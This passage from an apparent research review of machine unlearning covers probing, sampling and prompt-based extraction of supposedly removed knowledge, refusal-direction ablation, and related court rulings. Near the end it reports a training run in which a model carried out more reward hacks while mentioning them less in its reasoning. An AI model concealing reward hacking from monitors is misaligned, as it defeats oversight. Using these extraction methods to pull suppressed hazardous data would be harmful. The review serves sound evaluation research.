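Dang and colleagues studied representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU. These methods train a model so that its activations for forget-set text move toward a chosen target vector. The target can be random or a direction that a linear probe associates with a concept such as truthfulness. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's 1,273 biology questions for a model with 7 billion weights. Guessing would give 25%.

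| | Random target | Truthfulness target |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| After unlearning | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Logit lens, last layer | 26.8% | 28.0% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set texts | 59.0% | 25.3% |
| Removing the "unlearning direction" | 62.8% | 62.8% |

At the last layer, the logit lens is almost the same as the model's own output, so finding nothing there is unsurprising. But Dang and colleagues also found nothing with it at the other layers of these models. Five texts then restored nearly all the lost accuracy in the random-target model. Those texts could hardly have taught it the answers to more than a thousand questions, so most of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

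The lens missed the fact because activations show only what a model computes for a particular prompt. Dang and colleagues changed weights only in layers 5 to 7. This disrupts the computation early, so the later layers may never retrieve the fact, even though their weights are unchanged. If they don't retrieve it, the lens can't read it from the activations.

The truthfulness-target model suggests that relearning tests, like the lens, can miss knowledge that a model still has. Neither the lens nor fine-tuning on five texts recovered anything from it. For the last row of the table, Dang and colleagues averaged the difference between the unlearned and original models' activations to get a single direction, then removed that direction from the unlearned model. Accuracy returned almost to its original level. This seems more convincing than the bird experiment because it removes something from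 the model and adds no features that could contain the answers, though it requires a copy of the original model. Dang and colleagues accept that their methods may amount to "superficial masking".

Probes can miss information in a similar way. Samanta and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress 16 numbers into 4 and reconstruct them, then trained it to stop reporting one of the 16, the target. They scored each probe by how often it ranked an input that contained the target above one that didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. When the second round of training could change the whole network, the linear probe's score fell from 0.87 to 0.51, but a more flexible probe made of decision trees still scored 0.72. Adding a little noise to the activations lowered that score to 0.50, so the surviving signal was weak, but a tester using only the linear probe would have missed it.

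The result also depends on the choice of input. *The Unseen Threat* (Hsu, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) found that an unlearned image classifier could fail on a forgotten picture yet recognize slightly altered copies that a retrained model didn't. Such leftover knowledge affected more than 7% of the forgotten pictures in one dataset. A negative result therefore applies only to the readout, layers and inputs that the tester tried.

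### When a probe finds too much

A probe can also indicate knowledge that the model doesn't have. The probe is trained on the correct answers, so it may learn to associate the novelist's name with "Lisbon". It would then succeed on any model whose activations identify the name, including one that was never trained on her biography.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* and applied it to probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on.

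1. Give each distinct word a random label, and use that label wherever the word occurs.
2. Train the same kind of probe on these random labels.
3. Subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity.

The model can't have learned the random labels, so the probe must have learned any it predicts correctly. If a probe scores 97% on the real labels and 92% on the random ones, it could have learned most of the real task by itself. Scores of 96% and 70% are better evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that, when labeling words, linear probes had a larger gap between the two scores than multilayer probes with similar accuracy on the real labels. Testers therefore face a trade-off, because the flexible probes that catch faint traces are also more likely to learn the task themselves.

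Selectivity can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74% on random labels and so looked unselective, although the paper's other tests suggested otherwise. A probe can usually identify the word from the activations, which makes it easy to look up that word's random label. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for such a task is pure memorization, so the task is a poor comparison for real language, where a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

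Unlearning research has a better control when a retrained reference model exists, as on TOFU. The tester trains the same probe on the reference's activations. If the probe recovers 40% of the answers from the unlearned model and 38% from the reference, there is little evidence of retained knowledge. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* mainly compares unlearned models with the original, which leaves open how much its readout could have learned or guessed on its own. For the 7-billion-weight Llama2, a readout matrix from 4,096 activations to 32,000 tokens is large, with about 131 million weights.

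Testing a probe on new questions helps, but it can still learn the answers from related questions in its training set. A random split of TOFU's questions will usually put questions about the same author in both the training and test sets. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem by never testing a probe on activations from a chain of reasoning it trained on. The equivalent for TOFU is to put all the questions about an author in the same set.

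None of these controls shows that the model uses the information the probe finds. To show that, the tester has to change the information and check whether the behavior changes, on inputs both with and without the target. In the small network of Samanta and colleagues, one intervention made the silenced output larger but did not recover the behavior. The output rose even more when the target was absent, and its score was 0.16, much worse than guessing. Restoring a single saved number raised the score from 0.51 to 0.82, a partial recovery.

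### Locating and removing a tendency

Most of this evidence concerns facts. In *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) compared unlearning dangerous knowledge with unlearning a tendency to use toxic language, in four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Their training objective for dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%.

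Linear probes suggested why. In one of the models, the direction that separated toxic from harmless text differed greatly between layers. For most pairs of layers, the two directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated ones. The signal was also spread over many activations rather than dominated by a small group. Atil and colleagues therefore trained nine layers at once to stop representing toxic text along each layer's own direction, which reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%. Changing only one or two layers had almost no effect.

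Some tendencies are less spread out, and researchers can find and change them inside the model. Dang and colleagues used a single direction for refusal at one layer to raise an 8-billion-weight Llama's refusal rate on harmless test requests from 3.8% to 100%. When they instead trained the direction away, the model's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98.1% to 1.9%, but its general knowledge score also fell, from 63.8% to 55.1%.

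It is harder to tell whether Atil and colleagues removed the toxic behavior, because they measured toxicity in the output and didn't test whether it could return. Their method also trains the model against linear probes, and the experiments above show that information can survive when a linear probe fails to detect it. They cite earlier work on preference training, which teaches a model to favor some answers over others. That training left the components that promote toxic text largely in place, and the model learned to avoid activating them.

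Researchers disagree about how much it matters whether a tendency is removed or only suppressed, since reliable suppression might be enough. Someone who can recognize the bad behavior well enough to unlearn it can also penalize it in ordinary training, and gradient ascent on examples of the behavior is nearly the same as a penalty. The usual reply is that later training may disturb whatever suppresses the behavior, while a tendency that has been removed would be unlikely to reappear by accident. This is a good reason to want more than outputs free of the behavior, but it doesn't require making the behavior impossible to teach again, which is probably too much to ask.

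Neither approach works well for behavior that is hard to recognize. If developers penalize or unlearn deception only where they can easily detect it, the model may learn to be honest in those situations and deceptive elsewhere. A probe trained on the easy cases could also miss the rest. For tendencies that testers can recognize, the distinction between suppression and removal matters most to operators who keep training the model. They should repeat the tests after every training run, because further training may reactivate a dormant mechanism.

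## What prompting, repeated sampling and jailbreaks show

Probing or retraining a model requires access to its activations or weights, but most chatbot users can only send text and read the replies. Decoding-time methods are most likely to work against these users, who can still ask the same question many times, reword it, or add information to the prompt.

### Why one answer isn't enough

Greedy decoding hides every answer except the most likely one, but chatbots usually sample. If "Lisbon" has a probability of 0.15, someone who asks ten times has about an 80% chance of seeing it at least once.

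In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues turn this into a measure. A scoring program gives each answer a number from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals everything). Leak-at-k is the expected highest score among *k* independent answers to the same question. If the score can only be 0 or 1, and each answer leaks with probability *p*, leak-at-k is the probability of at least one leak:

1 − (1 − p)^k.

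If *p* is 2%, the probability that 100 answers are all clean is 0.98^100, or about 0.13, so leak-at-100 is about 87%. The average leak rate would still be 2%, however many answers the tester drew.

A person who can see the log-probabilities of whole answers doesn't need 100 attempts, because the 2% is visible the first time.

### Weight updates under repeated sampling

Reisizadeh and colleagues applied the measure to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that had to unlearn 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. They drew 200 answers to each of 400 questions from the model's full distribution. A second model judged whether each answer implied the correct one. The table shows the average leak-at-k.

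| | 1 answer | 16 answers | 128 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.8% | 72.3% | 88.6% |
| Retrained reference | 16.9% | 44.7% | 62.2% |
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 26.1% | 65.3% | 83.5% |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 20.6% | 55.8% | 74.5% |
| BLUR-NPO, a variant | 10.9% | 37.3% | 55.2% |
| RULE | 0.1% | 1.1% | 4.1% |

They conclude that current methods give only an "illusion" of forgetting. But the retrained reference model, which never saw these authors, also rises to 62.2%. Some of this must be guessing. If an author could plausibly write in any of ten genres, a model that picks one at random will name the right genre at least once in 20 answers about 88% of the time. Mistakes by the judge may also contribute. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would flag at least one of 128 such answers about 72% of the time.

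NPO should therefore be compared with the reference. With one answer, NPO closes about 69% of the gap between the original model and the reference, but with 128 answers it closes about 53%. Repeated sampling does reveal leakage that single answers miss, though much less than the rise from 20.6% to 74.5% suggests. BLUR-NPO leaks less than the reference at every number of answers.

RULE, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, repeatedly samples answers from the model, adds those containing leaked facts to the forget set, and trains the model again. It works very well for an operator who wants to keep the facts out of the output. But its score is so far below the reference's 62.2% that the gap could itself reveal the unlearning, as on MUSE.

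Under NPO, some questions leak often and others hardly ever. If every question leaked 20.6% of the time, a set of 16 answers would contain at least one leak about 98% of the time, but the measured figure is 55.8%.

Average leak rates hide how sampling changes the results for individual questions. The NPO model leaked on 19.0% of questions under greedy decoding and in 20.5% of answers under sampling. Questions that were clean under greedy decoding leaked in 10.7% of sampled answers, while those that had leaked did so in only 62.4%, so the two shifts nearly cancel in the average.

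One reason sampling finds leaks is that a single unlikely token can make the rest of the answer much more likely. One question on MUSE's news articles was about the cost of a practical driving test in Northern Ireland, which is £45.50. After the pound sign, the model gave the digit 4 a probability of 0.18, but it gave the final digit a probability of 0.86. Two of 500 sampled answers apparently gave the correct price. At that rate, someone who asked 128 times would have a 40% chance of seeing it.

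### Decoding settings as suppression

Operators usually control sampling with two settings. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely. Top-p limits the choice to the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

On TOFU, top-p affected leakage more than temperature did. With top-p at 0.2, leakage stayed almost flat as the number of answers grew, even at a temperature of 1, but with top-p at 1 it rose even at a temperature of 0.2. When the NPO model was asked to name an author born in Tel Aviv in 1930, the worst of its 128 answers with top-p at 0.2 was "Amos Golan", a made-up name that the retrained reference also produces. With top-p at 1, the worst answer was the true name, "Moshe Ben-David".

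In the earlier example, UCD left Porto with a probability of 0.51, Braga with 0.34 and Lisbon with 0.15. A top-p of 0.2 leaves only Porto. An operator can therefore get a good deal of protection by lowering top-p, though the text will be less varied. Anyone who runs the model themselves can set top-p back to 1.

A flat curve can also mean that the model is broken. On WMDP's biology questions, an NPO model stayed at 26%, close to chance, regardless of the settings or the number of answers sampled. When Reisizadeh and colleagues added the option "Sorry, I don't know the answer", the model chose it more than 90% of the time, and its free-form answers were gibberish.

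### Divergence Decoding on the same test

Merchant and Levy ran leak-at-k on TOFU with all three forms of Divergence Decoding. They report that the distilled model matched the retrained model and that the linear and rank forms "remain competitive". A retrained model is the right comparison, and the results are good evidence that a user who sees only text can extract little more by asking repeatedly than they could from a retrained model.

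If "competitive" means a slightly poorer match, the order is a little odd, because the distilled model learned only by imitating the linear system and yet would match the reference better than that system does. More faithful copying can't explain this, though chance or the details of training might.

They take the result to suggest that distillation does more than apply a "brittle surface-level correction". The result does show that the correction reaches less likely answers as well as the top one, but the Korean experiment showed that a model can match its reference's outputs and still relearn quickly.

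### What a run of clean answers allows

Suppose a tester draws 100 answers and none leaks. The true leak rate might be zero, or the tester might have been lucky. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose reporting the highest leak rate that is still compatible with the sample. With no leaks in *n* answers and 95% confidence, their bound works out as

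1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 100 answers this is about 3%, and for 1,024 it is about 0.3%. At a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 further answers would contain at least one leak about 95% of the time, and a popular chatbot can easily receive the same question 1,000 times.

Greedy decoding suggested that a published Llama 2 model had unlearned Harry Potter, but the upper bound on the probability of a leak was above 10% for 38% of the questions. This is weaker evidence of leakage than it may look, because the bound also depends on how many answers the testers sampled. With 28 answers and no leaks, it would still be just over 10%.

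Scholten and colleagues also tried to reduce leakage by training the model to be more certain of its answers on the forget set, so that repeated sampling would reveal less. At decoding time, they set the temperature to zero whenever the model is confident. The training didn't help when Reisizadeh and colleagues tested it on TOFU, where leak-at-128 was 76.4% with it and 74.5% for NPO without it.

These bounds hold for one prompt at a time. Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cover every possible input.

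### Changing the prompt

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, tested how many supposedly forgotten answers they could recover by changing the prompts and leaving the weights alone. They applied six weight-based unlearning methods, using three models with 7 to 14 billion weights and three benchmarks: MUSE's news articles, the Harry Potter books, and WMDP's biology questions. They used greedy decoding, so a recovered answer had to be the model's first choice. The table gives the share of answers recovered, averaged over the six methods, with repeated sampling for comparison.

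| | Repeated sampling | Changed prompts | Range across methods, changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 33.8% | 51.2% | 9.5% to 83.3% |
| Books | 15.3% | 30.7% | 14.3% to 50.0% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% | 39.6% to 65.2% |

Changing the prompt recovered more than sampling did for every method on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because unlearning mostly disturbs which words in a question the model relies on. They measured the model's reliance on each word by removing words one at a time and seeing how much the answer's probability changed. On the news questions, the unlearned models relied on roughly the same words as the original model in 69.6% of the cases where they answered correctly, but in only 35.4% of the cases where they had "forgotten". On WMDP the difference was small, 24.3% against 18.0%.

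Training for longer than recommended generally made answers harder to recover but caused the models to produce more nonsense, and no method did well on both measures.

The WMDP figure is the least convincing of the three. The questions have four options, and Zhang and colleagues tried several prompts per question. A model that guessed at random each time would "recover" 44% of the answers in two tries and 58% in three. News answers such as a sum of money are harder to guess, but the study doesn't report results for a retrained model, which are needed for comparison. One of its questions asks how much data a group of hackers stole from a Russian weapons-maker, and in *Leak@k* the retrained model also gave the correct answer, 100 gigabytes, at least once in 128 attempts.

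Zhang and colleagues also used the original model to help choose the prompts. An ordinary user does not have that model and would have to find a working prompt by trial and error. The recovery rates are therefore better evidence of what the unlearned models still hold than of what a typical user would extract.

The scoring method can make such figures too high or too low. Zhang and colleagues note that a common word-overlap score gives "100GB" a zero when the expected answer is "100 gigabytes", and that 37.5% of the correct answers in their data scored below 20 out of 100. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe a wrong answer that received an overlap score of 0.8 out of 1. The model wrote that an invented author "predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy", when the correct genre was historical fiction.

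None of the six methods works at decoding time, so the results don't directly apply to methods that do. With UCD, the helpers also receive the changed prompt, so the correction should hold as long as the forget-trained helper still recognizes the question. But a small helper may handle unusual wording or another language less well than the large model. The correction would then shrink even though the large model could still answer. GUARD depends on its classifier in a similar way. These are guesses based on how the methods work. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) compares prompt-based and fine-tuning-based unlearning on the same starting model, but it tests only the four fine-tuning methods on adversarial and multilingual questions.

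### When the prompt supplies the answer

Changing a prompt can also add information to it. If a user writes that the novelist was born in the capital of Portugal and asks for the city, any competent model will answer "Lisbon", even if it was never trained on her biography.

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that prompting limits what any unlearning method can do. Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still needs "cat", and it needs "big" and "striped" to describe zebras, so a user can define a tiger as a big striped cat and the model can reason about tigers again. They call this "ununlearning". It works even on a model retrained from scratch without the removed data, so no better unlearning algorithm can prevent it. They conclude that developers who want to forbid a topic also need filters.

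Their argument is conceptual, but it has experimental support. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out documents related to hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. The resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, far longer than models given conventional safeguards after training. These models are about as close as anyone has come to a retrained reference for this kind of knowledge. However, they could use the missing information when the prompt contained it, as it might if the model were connected to a search tool.

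Shumailov and colleagues limit their claim to forbidden topics and leave out privacy, which seems right. A chatbot that repeats someone's phone number after the user types it in has told the user nothing new, but it may help the user a good deal by applying a technical document they supply.

A correct answer isn't always proof that the model retained the information. The strength of the evidence depends on how likely the model would be to give that answer without having retained it. A model that has never seen a particular seven-digit phone number and guesses at random has about a 1 in 78,000 chance of producing it in 128 attempts. A correct number is strong evidence if the prompt didn't contain it, but a correct genre after 128 attempts is almost no evidence. The cleanest control is to give the retrained reference the same prompts the same number of times and count only the difference between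 the two models' results.

### What success and failure establish

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent. If a jailbreak works even once, and neither luck nor the prompt can account for the answer, the system already had the knowledge or ability. For example, a model that writes a persuasive scam email after 50 refusals was able to write one before the first refusal.

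A failed attempt to elicit a behavior or piece of knowledge does not show that other attempts will fail. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), an unlearned Llama model with 8 billion weights scored 33% on WMDP's biology questions, where chance is 25%. Five ways of rewording the questions gave scores between 33% and 39%, and a sixth gave 55%. Unless the sixth rewording hinted at the answers, the model had kept much of the knowledge. A tester who tried only the other five could reasonably have reported that the unlearning was robust to rewording.

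Even if all six had failed, the model might still have retained the knowledge, since some unlearned models resist every prompt tried but recover the knowledge after brief retraining.

The same asymmetry applies to tendencies. Scholten and colleagues put 100 harmful requests to three language models that had not undergone unlearning. The models generally looked safe under greedy decoding, but all three produced toxic answers when sampled repeatedly, which a developer checking one answer per request would have missed.

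When a behavior is suppressed at decoding time, a successful jailbreak shows a gap in the layer that steers or filters the output, and the operator may be able to close that gap without retraining the large model. Failed attempts to elicit the behavior are stronger evidence of suppression than of removal, because suppression is a claim only about outputs. They can support a statement such as "no leaks in 1,000 answers to each of these 400 questions, at these settings", but not a leak rate for untested prompts.

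## What deployed systems and legal duties show

Several companies have suppressed outputs in products on the market, and some of the people affected have gone to regulators or courts to ask for more than suppression. These disputes are about whether keeping material out of a model's answers meets the legal duty the complainant relies on, and benchmarks don't measure that.

### Names that ChatGPT would not write

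In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off with an error message instead of writing the name "David Mayer". Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* lists five more names that triggered the same error: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. An Ars Technica article, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, attributes the errors to a hard-coded filter that stops the model's output before it reaches the user.

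Hood's name was probably the first on the list. He is an Australian mayor who threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely claimed he had gone to prison for bribery. He was actually the whistleblower, according to TechSpot. A Techdirt reader noticed the block on his name about a month after the threat.

Removing training data might not have helped Hood. Presumably no document contained the false story, and the model combined details from true documents about a man, a bribery case and a prison sentence. Deleting those documents could have left the model with even less information. Hood needed ChatGPT to stop making the claim, and a filter can do that without anyone tracing the claim's source.

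This filter was hard to bypass but imprecise. TechSpot found that typing a name backwards and asking ChatGPT to reverse it didn't work, as expected if the filter checks the output text regardless of how the model produced it. But the filter also blocked true statements, and statements about anyone else called David Faber. 404 Media found that typing any of three of the names anywhere in a prompt, even in the middle of a conversation, produced the error. A law student could not ask about Zittrain's work on internet governance. A filter that matches names would also miss a false story that referred to someone only as "the mayor in the bribery case".

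The block applied only to the consumer apps. Willison (2024) notes in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* that it didn't affect OpenAI's API, which other companies' programs use to access its models. This shows that OpenAI had suppressed the names in ChatGPT without removing them from its models. "David Mayer" soon worked again in ChatGPT too.

### Complaints about data inside the model

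The Austrian privacy group noyb has questioned in two complaints whether such blocking is enough. In April 2024, it complained to Austria's data protection authority on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said that it could not correct the date but could block answers to prompts containing his name, which would also block everything else about him.

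The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, concerned a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. By then ChatGPT could search the web, and it no longer repeated the story. But noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model, and that a company isn't allowed to just hide such information from users while continuing to process it internally. The story's absence from ChatGPT's answers doesn't show whether the model still contains it. The model may also never have stored the story and may have made it up when asked, as a model retrained without a fictional author's biography makes up a name for her.

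Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which requires personal data to be accurate. Its Article 17 also gives people a right to erasure. As Ren and colleagues summarize it, the right applies when a company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has withdrawn. The right has exceptions, such as for certain kinds of research.

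A company can easily delete a record from a training dataset, but it is less clear whether it must also do something about a model that has already learned from the record. Bogen and colleagues say that machine learning researchers often read Article 17 as covering the model too, but that this reading is "very much up for debate". They consider it extreme to demand that a company delete a whole model at one person's request, since the model also learned from the data of thousands of others.

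The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 (Opinion 28/2024) that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract the personal data directly from it or obtain the data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

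An output filter can help with the second condition but not the first, because it does not change the weights. The operator of a hosted chatbot might argue that outsiders cannot extract anything directly, but that argument is weaker for the operator's own staff, who can switch the filter off, and it fails once the weights are public. The trained readouts and relearning attacks described earlier would be relevant evidence.

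If a model meets both conditions, it contains no personal data in the legal sense, so there is nothing to erase. If it doesn't, a filter leaves the data in the model, and it is hard to see how a filter alone could count as erasing them. The Board didn't rule on this, because the Irish regulator had asked only about anonymity, the "legitimate interest" that companies cite as their legal basis, and the consequences of unlawful training. The Board did say that regulators could order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model if that is proportionate and milder measures wouldn't be enough.

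### An agreement to keep the guardrails

Some copyright owners have accepted suppression as a response to part of their complaint. In October 2023, Universal, Concord and other music publishers sued Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, for training on their song lyrics and reproducing them. In January 2025, a federal judge in California approved an agreement about the reproduction of lyrics. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against it and to apply similar ones to future models. It may change the guardrails as long as they don't become materially less effective. If the publishers find that the guardrails are failing, they can notify Anthropic, which must investigate and reply in writing.

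The agreement sets up a procedure for repairing failures but doesn't guarantee any particular leak rate. That seems sensible for suppression, since nobody can test every prompt. A mathematical bound on outputs, such as near access-freeness, would be a stronger guarantee, but the publishers would still need a way to check whether it held in the product.

The agreement did not resolve the dispute about training. In March 2025, the same judge refused to order Anthropic to stop training on the publishers' lyrics while the case continued, because the publishers had not shown that the training would cause them irreparable harm. She did not decide whether the training was lawful.

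### Are memorized lyrics a copy?

A German court has held that suppressing lyrics isn't enough if the model still contains them. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, arguing that OpenAI's models had memorized them and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts verbatim in response to simple requests. On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich largely agreed. Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that the court granted GEMA an injunction, information and damages, and dismissed only a claim that attributing altered lyrics to the songwriters violated their personality rights.

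According to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the court was convinced that GPT-4 and GPT-4o contained the lyrics in a form from which they could be reproduced. It read "reproduction" broadly, as it thought EU copyright law required, so it made no difference that the models stored the lyrics as probability values rather than plain text. The court also rejected OpenAI's reliance on the exceptions for text and data mining because, in its view, these cover copies made for analysis, and the copies inside the models served no such purpose.

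The court therefore found two infringements. As CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* puts it, neither storing the lyrics in the model nor reproducing them in its answers is permissible. The order reflects this by prohibiting OpenAI both from reproducing the lyrics and from storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A perfect output filter would satisfy only the first prohibition. (OpenAI could perhaps satisfy the second by running the models on servers abroad, which wouldn't remove anything from them either.)

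In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court acknowledged that removing training data from a finished model is hard, but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that compliance may require several measures, such as filters now and licenses or retraining for later versions.

The judges inferred from the model's outputs that its weights contained the lyrics. This inference is sound for long verbatim passages, which chance can hardly explain, but suppression can hide the evidence it relies on. If OpenAI had filtered lyrics reliably, the weights would still have contained them, and GEMA would have had a much harder time proving it. The judgment also leaves open how a court would rule if a model recited a song only after a relearning attack, because simple requests were enough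 in this case.

The ruling isn't final, and OpenAI's appeal was still open on July 31, 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory says the ruling concerns only the nine lyrics, and that a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice, C-250/25, could clarify the underlying law. Also on July 31, the Munich court ruled largely for GEMA in a second case, against the music generator Suno. According to *KI-Urteil* (2026), Suno may not reproduce six songs, including "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young", or use them for training without permission. An output filter can't satisfy a ban on training. The Suno judgment isn't final either.

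### The opposite answer in London

One week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a photo agency, claimed that Stability had used about 12 million of its pictures to train the first version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining copyright claim was that the model was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

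Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes her finding that "the model weights are not themselves an infringing copy" and do not store one. She described the weights as the product of patterns and features that the model had learned in training.

| | GEMA v OpenAI | Getty Images v Stability AI |
|---|---|---|
| Type of model | Text | Images |
| What the claimant said about the weights | They contain the lyrics | Making them would have infringed copyright if done in the UK |
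| Court's finding about the weights | They contain copies | They are not an infringing copy |
| Court's finding about outputs | Reciting the lyrics infringes copyright | Some early versions infringed trade marks by generating watermarks |
| Appeal | OpenAI appealed | Getty received permission to appeal |

The two judgments conflict less than the third row suggests. As William Fry explains, Getty did not argue that Stable Diffusion stored its photographs, so the judge did not have to decide a dispute about memorization. The facts could also differ, since a language model can memorize a much-repeated song while an image model retains nothing recognizable of most of its 12 million pictures. The courts do seem to disagree about whether a model's weights can be a copy at all, but the London court might have ruled differently if the evidence had included verbatim outputs.

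In December 2025, Getty received permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". Getty argues that the term doesn't require an actual copy (Tobitt, 2025). If the appeal judges accept this, the outcome would depend on how a developer made the model, and showing that the weights contain nothing of the photographs would no longer help. Unlearning the photographs afterwards might not help either, because the resulting weights would still derive from the original training. Retraining a model from scratch without the photographs would avoid the problem.

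Neither case determines the law elsewhere or shows how much of their training data language models typically retain. The Munich ruling shows that a court can treat memorized text in the weights as an infringement separate from the output, so a company can no longer assume that filtering the output will defeat a copyright claim.

### Which law applies, and what is feasible

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal and suppression may fare differently under different legal provisions, so they examine US copyright, privacy and safety separately. They think removal may be necessary, though not sufficient, for material that is illegal to possess, such as child sexual abuse images. Ren and colleagues expect that data protection law may require strong guarantees of removal, whereas suppressing outputs may be enough for harmful knowledge.

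The practical case for suppression is strongest when the only sure alternative is retraining a large model. If a thousand people ask for erasure in a month, handling each request separately would take a thousand training runs. Bogen and colleagues mention batching as a partial remedy, where the developer leaves out all thousand people's data in a single new run. But months may pass between runs, and in the meantime a filter can keep ordinary users from reading about those people in the model's output.

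A company can reasonably block outputs immediately, delete the records from its dataset, and train its next model without them. The last step removes the records' influence only if the new model doesn't start from the old model's weights or any others trained on the records.

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning methods will ever deliver full compliance, and they advise policymakers to think in terms of reasonable best efforts. This advice is good when companies are honest about what they have done. A best-efforts standard is easier to abuse if a company can describe a filter as deletion, because the person who requested deletion can't tell the difference.

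### When training hides the signs of a behavior

A recent accident at Google is another reason to be cautious about judging a behavior by its visible signs. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the reasoning the model writes before answering. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task properly.

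Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. As training went on, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But features of the solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

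If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number that the model did not mention in its reasoning would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it did mention would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone who searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown. In a comparable run where the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

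This happened during training, so it changed the weights. A decoding-time filter leaves the weights unchanged, and the accident is not evidence that adding one makes a model more secretive. The risk would arise if a developer later used the filter's verdicts as a training signal, because the model could then learn to produce text that passes. One small run is also too little evidence to estimate how often such training backfires. It does show that a behavior can become more common while its signs become rarer. Google cites it as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

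### Hosted models and released weights

Every suppression measure in these cases depends on whoever controls decoding, which for a hosted model is the operator. OpenAI could block or unblock a name for all users of its apps at once, and Anthropic can repair a guardrail when a publisher reports a failure. But the operator has to apply a filter to every route to the model, and OpenAI did not apply its name filter to the API.

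When a model's weights are released, the user controls decoding. CMS's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* notes that people could pay to generate images with Stable Diffusion on Stability's website or download the model and run it themselves. Stability could filter the website's output but not that of downloaded copies, so an agreement like Anthropic's would have almost no effect on those copies.

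Removal is also harder once a model's weights have been released. A developer can publish a corrected version, but copies of the old one remain. Under Article 17, a company that has made personal data public must take reasonable steps to tell others processing the data that the person wants it erased. If a model's weights contain personal data, this might oblige the developer to notify the people who downloaded it, though the developer couldn't make them delete anything. The best time to remove something from an open-weight model is therefore before release, for instance by filtering the training data as O'Brien and colleagues did.

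People with a complaint about a model can investigate it more thoroughly if its weights are released. A songwriter who suspects that a hosted model has memorized her lyrics has to prompt it through any filters the operator has installed, and she can learn little about the weights from a refusal. If the weights are released, she can hire an expert to run the model without filters, read its logits and activations, and test whether it has memorized the lyrics.
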